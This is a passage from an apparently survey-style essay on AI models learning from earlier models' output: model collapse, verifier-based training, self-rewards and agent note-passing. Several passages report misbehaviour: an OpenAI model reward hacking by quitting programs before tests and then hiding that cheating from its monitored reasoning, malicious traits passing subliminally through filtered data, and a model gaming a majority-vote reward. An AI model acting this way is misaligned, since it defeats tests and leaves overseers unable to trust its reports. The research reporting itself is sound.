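More complex models departed from the prediction. OPT-125m, trained for ten generations on its own Wikipedia-style text, kept 59% of its rare words, although drift predicted 33%. This is probably because every generation restarted from Meta's original weights, which still encoded words missing from the latest text. The experiments by Shumailov's group also restarted from an already trained model, so they may understate what a fully closed chain would lose. A tiny model that wrote one letter at a time lost more rare words than predicted. It misspelled most of them in its first generation and kept only 4% after six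 generations, or 41% with 30% fresh text.

### When the facts change

None of these experiments could produce stale knowledge, because their source text, *On the Origin of Species*, doesn't change. Le first tried changing the text by sliding a window through Darwin and Melville between generations. With 30% fresh text, lineages of trigram models covered 81% of the current rare words when the window stayed still and 70% when the text changed completely each generation. But the models were only missing new words, and nothing they had copied had become false.

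Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Between generations, each person moved to another city with a probability that Le set, so that copies of earlier statements would become false. Human-written text gave each person's current city in sentences such as "X lives in Y". The 200 most prominent people appeared hundreds of times in each generation's text, and the 1,000 least prominent about once each.

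Some OPT-125m lineages restarted from Meta's weights in every generation, while others inherited the previous generation's weights. With 30% fresh text, the models gave the following answers, averaged over generations 6 to 10 and three seeds:

| Chance that a person moves, per generation | Restarted: correct (outdated) | Inherited: correct (outdated) | All text fresh: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
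| 5% | 20% (2%) | 55% (5%) | 53% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 20% | 15% (5%) | 40% (14%) | 52% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

When nobody moved, inheriting weights was a large advantage. Each generation added the facts in its training text to those it had inherited, so it held more facts than a model trained only on fresh text. Knowledge accumulated, but the additions came from the human text. When people moved often, the inherited weights also contained outdated addresses. At the highest rate of moving, the lineage gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on fresh text.

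Inherited weights still gave more correct answers than restarting did at every rate of change in the table. Their advantage over training on fresh text alone disappeared somewhere between 5% and 10% change per generation.

Le's equation treats loss and staleness separately. A lineage holds a fact if the fresh text supplies it, or if the previous generation held it, the copy preserved it and it is still true. Le measured supply and copying in a world where nothing changed, then used the equation to predict what would happen when people moved. For the less prominent people, restarted lineages matched the predictions to within about 2.5 percentage points on average. For the most prominent people, the predictions were off by up to 70 points, because facts about them had declined too little to measure. The equation also described inherited weights poorly, because weights aren't text that the next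 model copies.

Inheriting weights did worse on ordinary language. When Le trained lineages on research abstracts written after OPT's original training, inheriting weights raised the loss on rare words by 0.83 compared with training on fresh text, while restarting raised it by 0.48. The inherited lineages were still getting worse when the experiment ended. A lineage that carries its weights forward can accumulate simple facts while gradually losing the broader vocabulary it started with.

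### Filters that check only for resemblance

Developers rarely train on model output without filtering it. Whether a filter helps depends on what it measures, and many filters measure only how likely or typical a text is. Le compares these filters to conformist copying, because rare content by definition resembles other text less and so scores lower.

In the OPT-125m lineages, keeping the half of the output with the highest probability under the model reduced the rare words to 5% after ten generations. Keeping a random half left 57%, about the same as using no filter. The probability filter also made the samples far more repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940. It made no clear difference in the trigram lineages, perhaps because the probabilities from such a simple model don't distinguish whole sentences very sharply.

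Comparing the output with human text didn't help either. Le tried one filter that kept trigram sentences to which a model of separate human text gave a high probability, and another that kept sentences whose word sequences matched human ones. Both filters left only 2% or 3% of Darwin's rare words. Although they compare the output with outside text, they favour sentences that resemble the average human sentence. The filter that favoured rare words made predictions worse because it also kept the errors around those words.

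However, Le cites work by George Drayson and colleagues in which using a detector of machine-written text to select the training data prevented collapse. Such a detector penalises the habits that models overuse, so it works against conformity. Another group found that selecting text by its similarity to human writing had little effect when the training data still included human text. The damage in Le's lineages may therefore depend on repeatedly applying the filter to purely synthetic text.

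### Structure that rises and then falls

The language models in Le's study had at most 125 million weights. Guo and colleagues used two larger models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, with about 7 billion each. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these to produce the next generation. They ran ten generations with five seeds per condition.

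Common forms of language survived better than rare ones. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, and purely grammatical ones after about nine. Irregular verbs became regular, starting with the rare ones. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The order of loss closely followed a curve from earlier research on how people regularise language.

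The score for how regularly similar meanings took similar forms rose and then fell, as Guo and colleagues had predicted for text that nobody needs to understand. The rise could also have a simpler explanation, that the first few generations tidied up messy web text. To rule this out, the researchers started another lineage from artificial, perfectly regular text. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 by the third generation, then fell to 0.33. The fall is clear, but a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence against the simpler explanation.

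They then compared training on unfiltered output, on a random 70% of it, and on the best 70% as chosen by a task-based filter. For this filter, a larger model scored each passage by whether it could support answers to questions, whether it was consistent, and how well a summary preserved its meaning. The LLaMA-2 lineage started with a score of 0.41. After ten generations, it scored 0.31 without a filter and 0.33 with random selection, which was not a significant difference. With the task-based filter, it scored 0.48.

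Random filtering also had no effect in Le's experiments, so preserving anything depends on which output is kept. But the task-based filter, like the conversations in Kirby's experiments, tests whether a reader can use a passage, not whether the passage is true.

The filter may also have delayed the decline without stopping it. The score peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation and fell to 0.48 by the tenth. A longer run might have shown it falling further. Irregular verbs kept declining with the filter, though more slowly than without it.

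Both studies used few random seeds. With three runs per condition, as in some of Le's experiments, a standard rank test can't reach the usual 5% significance level even if the two sets of results don't overlap. The differences were mostly large compared with the variation between runs, so they are probably not due to chance. But rerunning the same model with a new seed doesn't show that a different model or text would behave the same way. Guo and colleagues' mistake about who wrote the *Nature* letter doesn't affect their measurements, but it is a reason to check their account of earlier work.

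### Learning from other models

Most of these lineages had only one parent per generation, whereas text on the web comes from many models. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied small groups of models that publish text and train on each other's. In one pair, the first model started with science questions and the second with school mathematics problems, and neither had access to the other's original data.

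After 15 generations of training on a mixture that was half synthetic text, the science model's loss on mathematics had fallen from 3.1 to 1.8, and it was no worse at science. When it trained only on its original data instead, its loss on mathematics rose to 3.5. When both models trained only on synthetic text, they still learned from each other but got worse at their own subjects.

The science model gained from a second cultural parent, as learners do in Enquist's model. But the exchange mainly spread knowledge that one model had already learned from human-written problems. It also made the models more alike. In a pair of Llama models, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 means identical in direction. If this continued, each model would have less to learn from the other.

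### How far this is from frontier training

Frontier developers don't train models the way Shumailov's group did. Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, so old human text remains available alongside new human text and synthetic text. Vu and colleagues compared developers' disclosures about the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that the developers reused some earlier data and added more. Most developers have disclosed little about their data since 2023, so this evidence is partly out of date.

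Vu and colleagues think the most realistic design accumulates all data but trains each model on a sample of limited size. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares three such designs. Schaeffer's group reports that error appears to stabilise when models train on samples from an accumulating collection, although nobody has proved that it must.

On this basis, Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how fast. They don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit. Several of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the design they judge realistic is their own, but their argument that existing web data isn't deleted is sound.

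The effect of scale is harder to assess. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 500 million times as many as Le used for each trigram model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that in a simple sampling model, the number of generations before only one outcome remains grows in proportion to the amount of data. With the data now available, this would take trillions of generations. But rare items disappear much sooner. If the next model trains only on synthetic text of the same length, a fact that appears once in 15 trillion tokens has a 37% chance of vanishing, the same chance "heliotrope" had in 30,000 words. A larger dataset makes more facts common enough to be safe, but it still contains rare ones.

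Larger models may not be safer from collapse either. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which increasing the size of the model or its data made collapse worse. No experiment in this section followed a frontier-sized model through ten generations.

Shumailov told Science News that collapse is unlikely to affect users of the big companies' products, because those companies watch their data closely and would notice problems early. He thought smaller developers were more at risk. A small developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own answers, and keeps neither the original data nor a record of what the model wrote, is much closer to the conditions in these experiments.

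## Experiments that train AI models on tested output

Most of the lineages that declined had learned from text that nobody had checked against the world. Developers can add that check by having a verifier score the model's attempts and training it on the successful ones. The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats. Le compares this filter to critical social learning, because it tests each copy against the world instead of favouring likely text.

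Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, so its average score is 0.25. A common algorithm strengthens right answers and weakens wrong ones in proportion to how far each score is from the average, which is 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This training therefore depends on occasional successes, much as skill in Henrich's model depends on the few learners who surpass their teacher.

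### Games, where the rules are the test

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero, ran this loop on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program looked ahead to pick a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, the network trained to predict both the search program's moves and the winner, so the next search started from better suggestions.

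Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* that AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost six. AlphaZero's knowledge compounded because each round of training built on games that previous versions had played. The rules of chess determined the result of each game, so the results it learned from were always correct.

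### Answers that a program can check

DeepSeek applied the loop to a language model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One version, R1-Zero, started from a model that had learned from ordinary text but had no further training on human-written solutions. A program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with known answers and ran its code against tests. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking its most common answer out of 64 attempts raised this to 86.7%.

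DeepSeek also trained smaller models on about 800,000 selected examples, most of them worked solutions. A model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the same competition after training on these examples, compared with 47.0% when it was trained by reinforcement learning instead. It did better by copying a stronger model's tested solutions than by searching for its own. By 2026, AI systems had moved from competition problems to proving long-open theorems, where a proof checker can test a proof even though nobody knows the answer in advance.

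### How many mistakes a verifier can make

Few tasks have a perfect verifier. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good one has to be when every question has two possible answers. Let *p* be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The training data then contain right and wrong answers in the ratio (1 − *p*)φ to *p*ψ. With unlimited data, the new model learns whichever kind is more common, so it ends up right if

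*p* < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If a verifier keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, most of the answers it keeps are right as long as the generator is wrong less than 75% of the time. For example, if the generator is wrong 60% of the time, 1,000 answers include 400 right ones and 600 wrong ones. The verifier keeps 360 of the right ones and 180 of the wrong ones, so two-thirds of the training data are right. The limit drops to 50% without a verifier, or with one that accepts good and bad proposals equally often, like the second Yi diviner.

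The researchers tested the idea on a small model that calculated eigenvalues, numbers that summarise what a matrix does. After training on 200,000 examples, it came within 1% of the right values on 20% of problems. The model was better at producing accurate answers than at identifying them. When the search kept 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was this accurate on 60% of problems, but the one the model ranked highest was accurate on only 19%.

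Feng and colleagues then trained new models on these answers. With 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original amount of data, the new model was worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model was more accurate than the generator even when the verifier accepted about half of the wrong answers. According to the formula, a generator that was wrong 80% of the time would have needed a stricter verifier. Wrong eigenvalues probably do less damage because they differ from each other, whereas when only two answers are possible, every mistake is the same.

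A more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select which of Llama-2's summaries to train on worked about as well as selecting at random. A model trained on the eighth of Llama-2's summaries that most resembled human-written ones beat a model trained on all the human-written summaries. But that selection relied on the human-written summaries, so the extra information still came from people.

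### A model rises to its verifier's level

Repeating the loop can turn a small error in the verifier into a lasting error in the model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier that accepts data close to its own predictions. They proved, for a simple statistical model, that each round moves the model part of the way towards the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct.

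Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round of training moves the model's estimate halfway to 11. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, then 10.25, then about 10.6, and gradually approaches 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises toward 1. Researchers who stopped after the second round would report a success and miss the later loss of much of that gain.

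In one experiment, a model that draws handwritten digits learned from 500 real images, while its verifier had learned from 60,000. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers kept the 10% of drawings of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. The final drawings scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. The model had indirectly acquired much of what the verifier had learned. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the drawings stopped improving early or got worse.

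This ceiling matters most when the verifier is another model with errors of its own. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts any valid proof, including one that nobody has thought of before, because it doesn't compare the proof with an example of a good one.

### Models that check their own work

A developer without an outside verifier can ask the model to judge its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit as the generation-verification gap, the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's check minus the accuracy of all its answers.

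Researchers gave models sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid. The largest Qwen-2 model got 8.8% of its attempts right, but among the attempts it favoured when checking them, about 25.8% were right, a gap of 17 points. A gap of this size could arise if, for example, 88 of 1,000 attempts were right and the model accepted 90% of these but only 25% of the 912 wrong ones. It would then keep 79 right answers and 228 wrong ones, so about 26% of the answers it kept would be right.

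Smaller models had no gap on these puzzles, although checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one. The gap was also close to zero for trivia questions, even for the largest model, which answered 41% of them correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics problems, the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to find a right answer when given many attempts, so their answers were becoming less varied.

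Agreement between answers is another internal test. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. On two of three problem sets, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, accuracy on new problems rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept improving it. By then, the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earned the full reward because its answers always agreed.

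Rewarding a model for giving the majority answer is a form of conformist copying. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the model towards the answer it was already most likely to give to a problem, whether or not that answer is correct.

Rewards based on a model's confidence fare no better in the long run. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tried several kinds of internal reward and found that performance always rose and then fell. The timing of this collapse depended more on the starting model than on the details of the training. Training lasted longer before the collapse if the model's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. The time until collapse also predicted how much a model would gain from training on true answers.

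### Why wrong rewards can help at first

Rewarding the majority answer helps even though the majority is often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by how the effects of different problems combine. All the problems in a batch change the same weights, and a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the mistakes on different problems are unrelated, they push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. With 256 problems, unrelated pushes add up to only 16 times the size of one, compared with 256 times for pushes in a shared direction.

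The researchers tested this by deliberately marking some answers wrongly. They chose these answers either at random or by a rule that marked long correct answers as wrong and short incorrect ones as right. They then compared the direction of each weight update with that of the update correct marks would have produced. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative score means the actual update points away from the one correct marks would have produced.

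| Share of answers marked wrongly | Random mistakes | Mistakes that follow a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. The result closely matches Henrich's distinction between learners who all make the same errors and learners whose errors vary. It also helps explain the later collapse, because a model that gives every problem the same answer makes the same mistake everywhere.

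Training on true answers still worked better. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of test problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 84.5% with true answers and 77.2% with majority rewards. Wilson and colleagues stopped after about 5,100 problems, possibly before a decline like the one in the run by Shafayat and colleagues, which peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. Both groups trained Qwen models, which can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, so early gains on these models are weak evidence that an internal test works.

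*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that training stayed stable when each answer was checked against the majority answer to a rephrased version of the question. This makes accidental agreement less likely, but a model that gave every question the same answer would still pass. Stopping training early also works, though a developer needs some problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

### Models that check each other

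*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a small society of language models built to imitate cumulative culture. Four models with 1 to 4 billion weights solved newly generated problems, and a solution entered their shared memory only if every other model approved it. The models also ranked the approved solutions by qualities such as clarity. After collecting 1,024 solutions, all four models trained on them and repeated the process.

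Average accuracy on four sets of test questions rose from 41.5% to 54.8%. Without the peer check it was 37.8%, lower than before any training. Removing any other part of the system lowered accuracy less, so the peer check seems to be why accuracy rose instead of falling. Not every gain was meaningful. The smallest model's 63% improvement on the AIME was a rise from 3.0% to 4.9%, which is less than one question out of 30.

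Peer checking works best when the models make different mistakes. If three checkers each wrongly approve 30% of bad solutions, all three will approve only 2.7% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if they make the same mistakes. Zhuang found that a mixed group improved faster and further than groups of similar models. But as the models train on the same solutions, they may become more alike, which would make their approval less informative.

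Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, studied generations of much simpler learners. In one task, an agent earned a reward for visiting coloured goals in the right order, which it didn't know at the start. Each new agent could watch one from the previous generation, but it also had to learn on its own. Performance rose over the generations and exceeded that of agents given the same total experience in a single lifetime. The gains depended on balancing copying with independent learning.

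In the totem-pole experiment, people who worked alone for longer outperformed chains of newcomers. An artificial agent that keeps training, however, can get stuck in habits it formed early. Starting again with a new agent may therefore help, as long as it can learn from the old one.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use their existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second view. It compares models before and after training, counting a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts succeeds.

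An untrained model might solve one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%. Training might then raise the first rate to 60% but lower the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve 30% of the problems on average, compared with 6% for the untrained model. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve the first and have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first.

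Yue and colleagues found this pattern across their mathematics tests. On one test, with 128 attempts at each problem, an untrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version. The researchers also read one untrained model's correct solutions to 25 school problems it rarely got right. They found sound reasoning for 24 of the problems, so the untrained models weren't just guessing. Distillation, by contrast, extended what a model could solve, because it brought in methods from a stronger teacher.

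Several groups have disputed the conclusion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, trained models kept their lead over base models even with many attempts. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, and it learned to solve some that the original model had failed at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same for training on tasks in a planned order. This is plausible because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and easier problems can prepare it to solve a harder one for the first time.

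The starting model strongly affects how much a model gains from training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only eight mathematics problems. A small Qwen model already trained on a great deal of mathematics gained 29.7 points on a standard test before its reward levelled off, while a Llama model gained 10.8. Eight answers can't contain that much mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from knowledge the models already had.

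Better reliability can still give a model a new ability when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step of a 20-step argument right half the time completes all 20 about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. It would be odd to say the first model already had the ability. The long-open theorems that AI systems have since proved are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit, since nobody would expect a model without reinforcement learning to produce such proofs in a few hundred attempts. These proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because developers also improved the underlying models and the search methods.

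The finding by Yue and colleagues is therefore better evidence about the models and short training runs of early 2025 than about a permanent limit. Their warning about lost variety is harder to dismiss, because Song and colleagues saw the same loss in a different kind of loop. The loss matters because a method that rarely works today may be what a later generation needs to solve a harder problem.

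### What a test leaves out

DeepSeek's test for R1-Zero measured mainly whether the final answer was right. The model's reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek had to add further training to fix this. Rahman and colleagues found a less visible problem in the Llama models, which reached full reward faster than the Qwen models, but often through reasoning that didn't support their answers. The Llama models also improved less on new problems.

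Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developer intended. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that trained on programming tasks. It learned to make programs quit before the tests ran, which the scoring system counted as a pass. The researchers then penalised the model for writing about such plans in its reasoning. With enough training under this penalty, it continued to cheat but stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

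Even the rules of a game test only the positions that players reach. KataGo, a Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, played at a superhuman level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent. KataGo had practised against itself and never played in the strange way that exposed the flaw.

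Training can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the test. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that didn't fit the required format, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

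Harmful traits spread in the same way. A teacher model that had learned to give malicious answers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed the wrong solutions and any that looked harmful. Student models trained on the remaining solutions still gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The man who copied his uncle's bow could see the unneeded features he was copying, but the harmful trait wasn't visible in the filtered solutions.

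The effect occurs because the student and teacher start with the same weights. The teacher acquires its trait through a small change to those weights, and training the student to imitate the teacher's output on almost any subject moves the student's weights in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single small training step. The traits generally didn't spread between models with different starting weights, so a developer could block them by starting the student and teacher from different models, even if checking the text wouldn't reveal the traits.

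## Experiments in which AI agents pass on written knowledge

A language model can also learn from earlier models without any training, by reading notes, instructions or old records before it starts a task. Its weights stay the same, so every generation begins with the same general ability, and whatever a model learns during a task is lost unless someone saves it. Many of these experiments use agents, which are models that can take actions, such as running a program, and see the results.

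Passing on notes is closer to human teaching than training a model is. The one large difference is that a computer can copy a note perfectly any number of times, whereas a story usually changes when a person retells it. Knowledge can still be lost when an agent writes a note or rewrites an older one, and the next agent may be unable to perform a skill from a written description.

### Chains that only retell

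Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran a version of Bartlett's experiment with six language models. In each chain, a model received a text written by a person and passed its own version to a fresh copy of itself, continuing for 50 steps. The model was told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, depending on the chain. Software measured each version's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

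The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicted the final value of each measure from its starting value. For example, if the final length is 400 characters plus 0.2 times the starting length, a text of 1,000 characters ends at 600 and one of 250 ends at 450. Another 50 steps would bring them to 520 and 490. Both are approaching 500, the position of the attractor. Its strength is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, where 1 would mean the starting text has no lasting influence.

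Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, while length fell with some models and rose with others. Results after the first step poorly predicted later ones. In one comparison, Mistral's first versions were less toxic than those of a small Llama model, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic.

None of these measures shows whether the facts survived. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. A stronger model split each version into separate claims and checked them against the original. One news story was about a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the story was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for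 a collision with a rock that caused an explosion.

The Llama model lost facts from news stories roughly four times as fast when translating them through Thai as through French. When each round passed through four languages, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds.

Instructing the models not to add, omit or change details reduced the loss. So did lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. With the temperature near zero, accuracy in French chains fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, probably because the text had reached a wording that translation into French and back left unchanged. Any mistakes from those two rounds also remain, since later models don't receive the original. The models in this study had only 7 to 9 billion weights, so larger ones may lose less.

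### Players who leave advice

An agent that also acts in a world can discover that its inherited advice is wrong. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, tested this with ten simple video games whose rules players had to work out. Their artificial player kept 20 candidate sets of rules, revised them based on what happened in the game, and used a language model to read and write advice. A language model playing on its own never solved more than one level of any game.

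Each chain had ten generations, and each player had two lives before it wrote a message for the next player. Performance rose in all eight games that the first generation hadn't already mastered, but in two of them later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In one of these two games, players can survive either by destroying the attackers or by recovering damaged bases. A message described only one strategy, which discouraged later players from exploring the other, much as teaching children one function of a toy discouraged them from exploring what else it could do. In the other game, a single wrong push could block all further progress, even for a player who knew the rules.

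False warnings can be especially persistent because someone who obeys one never collects the evidence that would disprove it. In a separate test, a person and an artificial player each received a message that wrongly called green blocks dangerous. Neither touched the blocks in their first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times.

### Handing over unfinished work

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of what an agent has worked out reaches its successor. The experiment used 56 small worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps but doesn't explain how they work. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the player has set the dials to match two of the lamps and made one further move.

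Each life was scored from 0 to 5. Agents that knew nothing averaged at most 2.2. Agents that had read the designer's note, which states all the rules in 300 characters or fewer, averaged at least 4.6. In the basic chain, eight agents played one life each and left a 300-character note for the next. For comparison, one agent played eight lives and remembered everything. The layout changed in every life, so a memorised route would be useless and successors needed to know the rules.

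All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life. To find out why, Liu ran two further kinds of chain. These are the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol in lives five to eight, on the ten worlds where it had lost most:

| What each agent starts with | What the writer of the note could read | Score |
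|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory (one agent throughout) | No note | 4.24 |

A newcomer with the full record did as well as the agent that had lived through it. Condensing the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.8. Writing each note from the previous note and a single life caused the largest loss, 1.8.

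Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only by comparing several lives. An agent that doesn't yet understand why it failed can't tell which observation matters, so it leaves that observation out and no successor sees it. The notes fit this account. A fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. At those rates, notes would settle at about 56% of the facts, and the actual share levelled off at 50%.

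Handovers lost almost nothing in worlds that the model could solve within two lives. In harder worlds, raising the note's limit to 1,500 characters increased the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the note then had room for raw observations. Asking the writer to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. Access to the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model.

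Liu chose the ten worlds for their large losses, so they exaggerate the problem. Across all 56 worlds, letting the writer read the full record recovered about 60% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss. The records of eight short lives also fit into a single reading, but those of a year's work wouldn't. Still, the result is consistent with Beppu and Griffiths's model of learners who inherit all the earlier evidence.

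People did better in a similar experiment. In 2021, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues found that chains of players who left messages improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The two results don't show that people are better at passing on knowledge, because Tessler's players could pass on a route, while many of Liu's worlds take more than one life to understand.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) gives another reason to keep the raw record. An agent that follows a mistaken rule produces runs shaped by that rule. Another agent that studies those runs may infer the same mistake, even if someone has since deleted the rule. Wang and colleagues found signs of this cycle but didn't show how much harm it did.

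One study compared four kinds of memory on three sets of tasks with three models. Storing rules alongside the records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set, and helped in the other two, both with the model Gemma. In eight of the nine, the best design stored only the records. It usually wrote new guidance for each task but never kept it afterwards. Some of the differences were small.

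### Untested and tested notes

Agents can also check what they store. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that used their own past runs as examples. Each started with a small set of examples and then followed one of four policies:

| What the agent added to its memory | Questions about patient records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
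|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that agreed with the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On two of the tasks, storing everything was clearly worse than storing nothing. The agents closely imitated old runs that resembled the current task, including the mistakes, and then stored the result as a new example. Storing only the runs that a language model approved helped a lot with patient records but wasn't reliable enough for driving. The policy in the last row worked best, but it requires the true answers, which an agent at work seldom has.

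Many developers now give agents "skills", folders of written instructions that may include programs. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections and tested some of them on 87 tasks. Skills that people had written and selected raised the agents' average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

Three of the agents also wrote their own skills. Each agent wrote the instructions in one session, without solving the task, and then tried to use them in a fresh session. Their success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, whereas human-written skills had raised success rates by 18 to 25 points.

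This result is weaker evidence against untested notes than it looks. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs by two of the agents. In ten of them, the agent never opened the notes, so their content can't have misled it. In another case, writing the notes used up the time for the task. One agent did follow a note that required the wrong unit, and its answer was off by a factor of 1,000, but the benchmark's makers later changed the test to accept that unit as well.

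Other researchers found untested notes useless rather than harmful. In *SkillAxe*, Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) measured no gain from skills that models wrote unaided. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports no significant gain on 56 tasks with nine model configurations.

Notes improve when agents test and revise them. In *VeriHarness* (2026), an agent built a library of instructions for checking its own work. It proposed changes after failures on practice tasks, and a new version replaced the old one only if it scored at least as well on those tasks. A library built from nothing raised scores on separate tasks by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another, and beat a library that people had written. The agent got the best results when it started from the human-written library. This comes close to compounding, because each accepted version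 built on the last while the model stayed the same.

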